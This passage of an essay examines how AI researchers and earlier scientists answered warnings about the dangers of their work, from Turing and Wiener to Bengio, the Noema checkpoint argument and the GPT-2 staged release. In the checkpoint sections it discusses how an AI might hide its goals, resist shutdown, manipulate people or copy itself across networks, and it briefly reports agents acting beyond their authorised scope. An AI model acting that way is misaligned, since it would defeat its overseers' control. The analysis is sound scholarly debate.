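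The dispute about radioactive fallout supports this reading. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, far more powerful than its designers had expected, covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. Brown describes an unconvincing official attempt to calm the public, which Rotblat undermined by working out from the dust's composition what kind of bomb had produced it. By 1958 Teller was arguing in a book for general readers that worldwide fallout was no more dangerous than being slightly overweight. The harm from small doses of radiation was uncertain, so a weapons scientist could again deny that they were dangerous.

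The bomb brought physicists far more government funding and public standing, so they could admit how dangerous their work was without losing their grants. They risked only their self-image, and perhaps their careers if they protested. A machine learning researcher who accepts the extinction argument may be supporting a case for halting the research, and with it the funding. Because physicists did not face that threat, their history cannot show whether it leads machine learning researchers to dismiss AI risk.

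In the 1970s, biologists proposed a pause in some of their own research on recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms and growing them in bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, after another biologist warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that used DNA from viruses that cause tumours or infect animals. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. These biologists raised the alarm despite having as much reputation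 and funding at stake as Millikan had, but they also had something to gain by speaking up. Acting first let them largely set the rules themselves and gave them a better chance of avoiding legislation, and the organisers of the meeting left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The biologists could also name the risky experiments, stop them for a few months and carry on with the rest of their work. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it and said that the danger had been imaginary.

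## How AI researchers have answered risk arguments in print

Like the physicists, AI researchers left a record of their responses to warnings. Their replies have appeared in journals, magazines and books since 1950, so anyone can compare them with the arguments they address. Several of these writers worked on AI before machine learning dominated it, and they were also accused of protecting their field.

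### Five questions to ask of a reply

Five questions help distinguish substantive from defensive replies to the argument that capable AI systems with slightly wrong goals pose an existential risk.

1. Does the reply deny a premise or an inference? "No machine will ever plan better than people" does. "AI will cure diseases" does not, because a technology could cure diseases and still escape control.
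2. Does it address the claim or the person making it, for instance the critic's salary or lack of a computer science degree?
3. Would the writer apply the same standard to welcome news, such as forecasts of abundance?
4. Does the writer say what evidence would change the conclusion?
5. If the stated reason fails, does the conclusion move?

These five tests are rules of thumb that no psychologist has validated. They sort replies rather than people, because a reply can pass all five and be correct even if its writer wanted to protect the field. People with good reasons for their views sometimes answer a reporter with a joke, so long written replies are better evidence than remarks, and a series of replies over many years is better still.

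### Turing's "heads in the sand"

Before AI research was a profession, Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, suspected that wishful thinking influenced views on machine intelligence. In his paper on whether machines can think, one objection Turing (1950) discussed was "Heads in the Sand", the view that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the question. He expected it to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more highly than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested offering consolation instead.

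Turing was describing a wish to remain superior, which anyone might have, whereas the defensiveness hypothesis concerns a wish to protect a profession. The wish to remain superior is a motive to deny that machines can think, but professional pride is a motive to believe it, because someone who builds thinking machines for a living would be proud to succeed. Professional pride would motivate disbelief only about whether such machines are dangerous.

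In the same paper Turing gave an innocent explanation of the same disbelief. People have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and naturally conclude that all machines must be like that. He could not say which explanation applied to a given sceptic, but he noticed one sign. He thought that people who relied on mathematical arguments would mostly accept his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, as a basis for discussion. People with their heads in the sand "would probably not be interested in any criteria". This is an early form of the fourth question in the list above.

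Turing also answered an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He replied that machines often surprised him, since he rarely worked out in full what his instructions implied. In a 1951 talk, he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with Lovelace's idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought the public had adopted this idea as a reason to ignore the dangers, inferring from it that people can always step in and change what a machine does.

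Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM that adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board by comparing won games with lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but warned that they might understand it too late, as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signals from his limbs about where they are.

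Wiener argued that a machine could do harm without rebelling. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons that had trained on war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. Later writers on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its designers intend, have often quoted this conclusion.

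Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and outputs only what people have put into it, apart from rare malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who believed otherwise, he said, must believe in magic or deny that people have wills.

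Samuel, who knew more about learning programs than almost anyone, denied that a machine could have a will of its own. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on that premise. He worried that a machine would do exactly what it was told, like the fairy-tale genie that grants a wish as spoken. His bottle factory carries out its programmer's instructions perfectly and still ruins its owner, and a machine can derive a disastrous subgoal from an instruction while following every rule it was given.

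Samuel and his employer, IBM, had reasons to want the fear of computers to go away. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that American manufacturers went from seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later, amid widespread alarm about automation. A 1960 newspaper clipping, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, has a headline about IBM experts who say electronic brains are no threat. Samuel took the same position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), whose abstract begins by declaring that artificial intelligence is "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

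Samuel's views two decades later are unusually well documented because the Stanford computer he used preserved his drafts. In March 1981, in his late seventies, he was writing comments on an article from the early 1950s in which Wiener had been calmer about automation. Samuel (1981) praised the article and accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He acknowledged that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far simpler than brains. Samuel also acknowledged that computers had since become far more complex, but wrote that "the conclusion is still valid".

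Samuel kept a reassuring conclusion after admitting that the reason its author gave for it had weakened, which looks like a failure of the fifth test. But Samuel's own reason had always been that machines lack a will, and greater complexity doesn't obviously supply one. Twenty years had also passed without the disasters Wiener feared, which was evidence, though only about the machines of those years. Samuel's drafts are less consistent about how Wiener would have reacted to the new developments. In one passage, Samuel supposed that they would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession. In the version dated a day earlier, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he wrote that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

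Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for man's failings. Wiener himself had blamed people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said it arises if people are not realistic about what machines can do. Judging by these texts, Samuel had a substantive objection to a claim that Wiener's argument did not depend on, and over time he added a diagnosis of Wiener's mind.

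### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the start of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging or treating a patient, even if computers could do them. He warned that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on citizens. He also quoted Wiener's point that people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished its task, and said this had already happened with large programs that nobody fully understood.

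Joseph Weizenbaum attacked colleagues by name in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's AI laboratory, had asked in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum took the implied answer, "nothing", as a sign of what was wrong with the field. McCarthy replied that year in a review, *An Unreasonable Book*, which opened by calling the book "moralistic and incoherent". He said its arguments frightened him because Weizenbaum's vague idea of obscene research could let activist bureaucrats ban whatever they disliked.

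If identity threat produces defensive replies, one would expect McCarthy's review to be defensive, since Weizenbaum, a fellow insider, had accused him of holding an immoral view of human beings, and his laboratory depended on government money. Parts of the review do read like a counter-attack, but McCarthy also answered the argument. He stood by his question about judges, though he conceded that people might only "eventually" be able to tell the computer what judges know, and he restricted the question to knowledge that one person can reliably teach another. He said that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people, but that computer science could not yet do this. He thus specified what evidence would settle the matter, which Weizenbaum did not do because he thought some uses were wrong whatever their results.

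McCarthy feared that officials might use the book's argument to justify censorship, and that fear could be reasonable even if Weizenbaum was right about the technology. It belongs with the later dispute over who should decide what researchers may publish. Catastrophe was a small part of Weizenbaum's book, so the exchange is better evidence of how the field took moral criticism than of how it judged existential risk.

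### Mars and the "foreseeable horizon"

By 2015 Bostrom's book on superintelligence had brought the argument for AI risk to a wide audience. At a conference that March, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. According to *The Register*, he said the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how anyone could work on it productively now.

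Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars rests on two substantive objections, that the danger is distant and that early work on it would be wasted. These objections would weaken if advanced AI came sooner or if useful research turned out to be possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. His comparison emphasizes the field's goal, since many of Ng's colleagues in 2015 were trying to build machines as capable as humans, while nobody was filling Mars with people.

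In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Ng publicly invited people who worried about extinction to explain their case to him. He concluded that their arguments were vague and amounted to saying that it could happen. Later that year he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software. His conclusion had not changed, but his emphasis had moved from how distant the risk was to the lack of a clear mechanism, and then to other people's motives. The defensiveness hypothesis predicts this pattern. But asking for a mechanism is reasonable, he may have wanted one all along, and he sought out his critics rather than avoiding a threatening message.

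Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the question by surveying experts. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent one question to 193 of its Fellows, a title given to distinguished researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied.

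| Answer offered | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". This grouped someone who expected it in 2045 with someone who thought it impossible, and obscured that three-quarters of the Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive. The question was about timing, so the answers could not show whether anyone considered it a threat.

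Russell was one of the 54. That November, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which pointed out that Etzioni had counted Russell among those who saw no threat. They argued that the result agreed with Bostrom's own survey data, in which most respondents put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. They also noted that Bostrom's case did not depend on a date, and said that people do not ignore the later effects of climate change just because those effects are more than 25 years off.

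Etzioni's article was less critical of evidence that suited him than of Bostrom's. He had faulted Bostrom for leaving out response rates and the wording of questions and for relying partly on respondents in Greece. He did report his own response rate and wording, but he then drew a conclusion about danger from a survey that had not asked about it. He also printed a Fellow's comment calling Bostrom a "professional scare monger". Dafoe and Russell had similar failings. They accused Etzioni of setting a trap with his survey question, though careless questions are more common than deliberately misleading ones. To show that experts were worried, they cited a finding that more than half of the most-cited researchers gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but that finding came from 29 people and included outcomes well short of catastrophe.

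In a 2020 article in the same magazine, Etzioni listed "canaries", developments that would warn that human-level AI was near. They included programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Few sceptics have published such a list, which readers can check against events. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, which partly meets the self-driving car criterion.

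### Two catalogues of objections

Russell collected the field's replies in a chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019) called "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" and sorted them under headings that include denial, deflection and tribalism. One denial he reports is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so there is no need to worry about superhuman AI. Another comes from a 2016 report by a panel of AI experts that Stanford University convened, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell thought this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly taken that view, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure.

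Russell says researchers gave up their field's founding ambition during its fastest progress because the debate had become tribal. Raising a risk looked like joining an attack on AI, so people defended AI with whatever arguments they could find. He mentions a Washington think tank that gave its annual Luddite award to people who warned about AI, and remarks that Turing and Wiener would be Luddites by that definition.

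The panel's sentence is probably the best single piece of evidence for the defensiveness hypothesis in these exchanges, because the writers denied something their profession had reason to be proud of when the alternative was to admit a danger. But it is only one sentence, and "superhuman robots" in a passage about films may have meant only the robots in films. Russell chose the worst replies he had heard and often didn't say who made them, so nobody can tell how typical they were. He also has a position to protect, having founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk. In his chapter, though, he answers arguments as well as diagnosing people. For example, some people say we could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He replies that a robot sent for coffee would have a reason to prevent this, because it can't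 fetch the coffee if it is dead.

Bengio's July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies to thirteen groups of people, from those who think human-level AI is centuries away to those who think treaties will not work. About half of their positions are about how to respond to the danger, for instance that slowing down would let China win, or that publishing the code and internal settings of advanced systems would let good AIs outnumber bad ones. Someone can hold any of these and still accept every premise of the risk argument, so counting them as dismissals would exaggerate how much of the field denies the risk.

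Bengio answers people who say that chatbots only predict the next word by arguing that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, regardless of the underlying process. He answers people who trust companies to build only safe systems with the example of a developer who gives an AI a goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach the goal while following the rules under every interpretation, there is no problem. If the goal and the rules conflict, the AI will look for an interpretation that satisfies the letter of the rules, as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in the law.

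The tests apply to Bengio too. He says that many arguments for speeding up come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with a financial interest, and that opponents of regulation often have a personal stake. That may be true, but it is a claim about the people rather than their arguments. He also asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, but accepts a plausible argument as enough to justify worry. He bases this asymmetry on the size of the possible loss, but it would be just as convenient for someone who had already decided to worry. Because nobody can prove the safety of a machine that does not exist, it also makes the sceptic's task nearly impossible.

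He does better on evidence. He says a technical method for demonstrably controlling advanced systems would reassure him, and he concedes that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people. He also admits that he and most AI researchers had thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away, and he changed his view when that forecast failed.

### Distraction and human frailty

Torben Swoboda and six co-authors took a more formal approach in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. They reconstructed three common objections from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, numbered the premises, and assessed whether each was true. They did not claim that any one critic held every premise of an argument. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling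 for a pause in AI development, so the group also had a side in the debate.

The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, such talk increases investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. They found little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite evidence collected by the blogger Erich Grunewald that interest in AI ethics and funding for its organisations had held steady or grown.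 They accept that some distraction could occur, since work on present harms, such as removing bias from training data, might not help people control AI.

The distraction argument doesn't dispute the premises of the risk argument, because a real danger can also distract from other real dangers. By the first test, then, it is not an objection to existential risk. But it is often a sincere argument about priorities, and the defensiveness hypothesis doesn't fit some of the best-known people who make it. Timnit Gebru, for example, is among the industry's harshest critics, and the present harms she documents damage the field's reputation. The hypothesis fits better when the speaker works for a company that sells AI, such as Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, or Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere. Even then, the argument works partly against the speaker's interests, since it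 gives regulators a reason to examine the company's present products.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI poses an existential risk only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice. People already have good reasons to curb these failings, the argument goes, so studying superintelligence is largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues grant much of this but object to the conclusion. They argue that finding out which human failings matter may require thinking about the worst scenarios. And if every disaster with a technology counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and gives no guidance.

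### The checkpoint argument

The best-developed sceptical reply, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, appeared in *Noema* magazine in July 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that people would have many chances to stop a rogue AI before it could kill them. Three of the four writers are university researchers at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

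1. Suppose that superintelligence, an AI generally better than people at almost any cognitive task, is possible.
2. When one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming, or by changing the environment.
3. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its power, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve humanity, much as people need the plants that make oxygen.
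4. This dependence would end only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres all ran without people. Robotics lags far behind software, so that is a long way off.
5. AI could kill people directly in large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and governments would first have to build such autonomous weapons.
6. AI could harm the climate only by using more energy, and people decide how many data centres to build.
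7. People would see these steps coming and could intervene at each one.
8. Extinction by a rogue AI is therefore very unlikely for now, and people will know in advance if it becomes more likely.

The reply by Richards and colleagues does well on most of the tests. They grant the premise of superintelligence and deny later ones. They accept that most people who raise the alarm are sincerely concerned. They also say what would change their conclusion, describing the checkpoints as "red flags" that would show when the risk deserves priority.

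Richards and colleagues say that the unknowns in AI grow so fast that planning around distant forecasts is impractical, but they make reassuring forecasts of their own in the same essay. They predict that AI will probably become dramatically more energy-efficient and play an important role in clean power, and that robotics is unlikely to catch up with software. They also suggest that most researchers may have stayed in the field because they sense at some level that extinction is a distant prospect. But researchers protecting their careers would stay too, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos stayed while knowing how dangerous their work was.

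The third premise is the weakest. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but it could still take control from them for good. The argument as stated covers only extinction. Dependence also gives an AI whose goals conflict with people's a reason to hide those goals until it no longer needs help, so the seventh premise would fail when it mattered. Bengio adds that human-level AI could do robotics research, so the lag in robotics might be shorter than it looks.

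Swoboda and colleagues dispute the fifth and seventh premises. They argue that a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems without anyone granting it access, make money on financial markets, and manipulate people into acting for it. It could also copy itself across many networks before anyone tried to shut it down. They find checkpoints before superintelligence more promising, but point out that large models develop abilities their developers did not predict, that tools for explaining how models work can mislead, and that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

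The case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, it will beat almost any obstacle one can name. Richards and colleagues could fairly reply that this assumes what it should prove, since nobody knows how far persuasion can go, and chip factories take years to build however good the planner is. They did anticipate manipulation, but they proposed countering it with training and software, as we do with phishing emails, and that works only if defences improve as fast as the attacker. So the two sides disagree about whether an AI could deceive or persuade people well enough while it still needed them, which researchers can partly test on systems weaker than a superintelligence.

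Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made a cruder version of this argument in 2016, when he suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. ZDNET's headline about his remarks told readers to ignore Elon Musk's fears because Musk was not a computer scientist. Wiener had already answered Schmidt's argument in 1960, when he wrote that people may not know when to turn a machine off until it is too late. By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he was thinking mainly of malicious people using it.

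### Which objections have lost ground

Of the arguments for dismissing AI risk, "it is too far off" has weakened the most. It was right for decades, and people who doubted in 1960 that thinking machines were close forecast better than most enthusiasts. Ng's "hundreds of years" is much harder to defend now. Bengio's essay includes a chart of AI results on standard tests of vision, language and mathematics, and by 2024 models had passed the human level on many of them. These tests are narrower than the skills they are named after, and nobody has built a superintelligence. But 25 years from Etzioni's survey is only 2041, and laws and treaties can take decades. Researchers who rejected the risk only because it was distant now need another reason if they still reject it.

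Samuel's claim that machines do only what people tell them was weak even when he made it, about a program that had learned to beat him. It is weaker for modern systems, because engineers write the procedure a system learns by and do not directly design what it learns to do. In 2026, AI agents at leading companies acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. Samuel may still be right on the narrower point that a machine has no will in the human sense, but Wiener's argument does not depend on machines having one.

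Richards and colleagues compared the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite loss should govern a person's life. The comparison also looks less apt, because it works only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny, which is in dispute. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and most people would not call a 5% chance of a house fire a Pascal's wager. The survey may be a poor guide to the true risk, but it shows that people making the comparison could not assume the probability was tiny.

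Other objections have held up better. AI still depends on power stations, mines and chip factories that people run, so the fourth premise of the checkpoint argument is still true. Nobody can reliably calculate the probability of catastrophe, and Bengio accepts that expert guesses alone are not enough to set policy. Above all, sceptics can still deny that training will give a highly capable system lasting goals that conflict with human interests. Bengio points to early signs of systems seeking power or tampering with their own rewards, but he also says the scientific disagreement about loss of control is unresolved.

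## GPT-2 and the norm of open publication

When John McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in 1976, he feared that activist bureaucrats would ban research. In February 2019 a restriction came from inside the field. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Many machine learning researchers reacted angrily. One possible reason, according to the defensiveness hypothesis, is that calling a program too dangerous to share implies that colleagues who share theirs are careless. But scientists also had a much older objection to secrecy that had nothing to do with AI.

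### Science as common property

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that scientists feel bound to follow. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. He argued that findings come from collaboration and belong to the community, so a discoverer can claim recognition for a result but cannot control who uses it. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left important discoveries unpublished and whom Aldous Huxley judged selfish and anti-social. Merton noted that scientists condemn such silence even when the person gains nothing by it.

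Merton inferred the norms partly from the moral indignation scientists show when somebody breaks them. He would therefore have expected anger at a laboratory that withheld its work, even if nobody felt accused. Scientists also have a stake in the norm of open publication, because they earn esteem only for what they publish.

Machine learning researchers hold a strong form of this norm. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) recounts how the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned in 2001 and founded a free one. By 2018 the main conferences charged nothing to read or publish a paper, and researchers routinely posted preprints and code. In April that year Springer Nature was preparing a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, rallied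 colleagues behind a statement whose signers promised not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. LeCun signed, according to *Asian Scientist*. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) excerpts a *Science* report that about 3,000 people had signed by 15 May. Dietterich said the aim was to lower the barriers for scientists with few resources. The signers also objected to open journals that charge authors a fee.

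The boycott shows that researchers defended openness against a commercial publisher when nobody was warning of danger. It is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because most signers already published at conferences and gave up little. It also concerned the price of papers, so a person could sign it without believing that laboratories must release every model they train.

### What OpenAI withheld

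GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on eight million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI posted *Better language models and their implications* and released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

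OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It called the decision to withhold it an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that a delay would give the field time to discuss the consequences. Dario Amodei was among the seven people who signed the post.

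In May OpenAI adopted a policy of staged release, which means publishing smaller or restricted versions of a model first so that the developer can watch for misuse. The sizes below come from OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI's earlier posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.

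| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the follow-up report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for detecting GPT-2's text |

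### What researchers objected to

Some critics objected that without the model, the data or the training code, outsiders could not reproduce OpenAI's results or study the danger it described. The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reports the argument that openness matters most when research could do harm, because other researchers can then look for faults and develop countermeasures. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident people would put the model to more good uses than bad, and that they were considering access for vetted researchers. The dispute was substantive, since both sides made claims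 about whether withholding the model would reduce harm. OpenAI partly met the objection when it began sharing the larger models with partners, although Solaiman and colleagues conceded that private sharing could disadvantage researchers who could not afford to train such models.

Others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote a day after the announcement that academics who study language processing had reacted mostly negatively, and that many claimed OpenAI was withholding the model only to attract the media. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before publication but that no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduces his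 message and an earlier one in which Jack Clark of OpenAI said that the purpose was partly to start a conversation about how to assess such risks.

The charge of publicity-seeking is a claim about motive, which would normally count as a defensive reply, but Gardner based it on a fact that others could check. Merton's account explains why that fact matters. He thought scientists were honest largely because expert colleagues check their claims, and he expected them to be tempted to break the norms when they dealt mainly with laypeople. By briefing journalists first, OpenAI presented its claims to people who could not evaluate them. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) similarly argues that OpenAI must have wanted press coverage because it gave reporters access. That is probably true, but a laboratory that sincerely wants a public debate also needs press coverage, so the reporters' access doesn't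 show whether OpenAI was sincerely worried or promoting itself.

The remaining complaint from Howard's academics was closer to wounded pride. They said the press should not have covered GPT-2 because it was "nothing special". OpenAI itself had described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. On a test called LAMBADA, which asks a program to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 raised the best accuracy only from 59% to 63%. But perplexity on the same test, which measures how uncertain a model is about the right word, fell from 99 to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* relied on the perplexity result. It was fair to call GPT-2 either unremarkable or a large improvement, since it used no new method but worked much better.

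The objection that GPT-2 was "nothing special" is a reasonable complaint about newspaper coverage but a poor answer to a warning about misuse, because an unoriginal program can still write convincing spam. Of the three objections, this one looks most like the defensive replies in earlier cases. According to an essay on ZeusNews, two well-known academics, Yoav Goldberg and Ben Recht, made jokes at OpenAI's expense, though the jokes are weak evidence of what either of them believed.

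### What the follow-up study found

Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: those with little skill, moderately skilled programmers who might build tools for spam, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found some people discussing how to misuse the model, but no direct misuse and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Most of those people understood little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussions to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning had probably created some of the interest it was meant to prevent.

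GPT-2's writing could still deceive readers. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people fake news articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. They found the two largest models' articles credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies, and it then produced text consistent with each one.

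By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students linked to Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer stop a determined person.

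These findings support the critics on one point, since OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought. But there may have been no visible misuse because GPT-2 wasn't useful enough to abuse, because the delay worked, or because the capable abusers were hidden. The researchers could not observe state-sponsored groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. OpenAI was also judging its own policy, and had an incentive to conclude that both its caution and its final release had been wise.

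### The fission papers, 1939 to 1940

Physicists had a similar dispute eighty years earlier over Szilard's campaign to keep fission results secret, which the historian Spencer Weart traced in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might need to keep their results private if fission released neutrons. He promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable arrived for weeks, and in March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

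At Columbia, Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. He had agreed to delay his own paper if the majority wanted that, but when the French paper came out he argued that nothing was left to hide. Szilard's friends then proposed a formal scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Blackett, who had once discouraged Szilard, supported the plan. In early April, Joliot replied that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, and then said he would publish.

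Joliot's group had several reasons for publishing, which Weart reconstructed mainly from their later recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The group doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. They also feared that rivals would publish first, making it harder for them to raise money for developing nuclear power. Principle, rivalry and funding all favoured publishing, and the group may not have known which mattered most. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away. The group's next paper, printed on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons, and it prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

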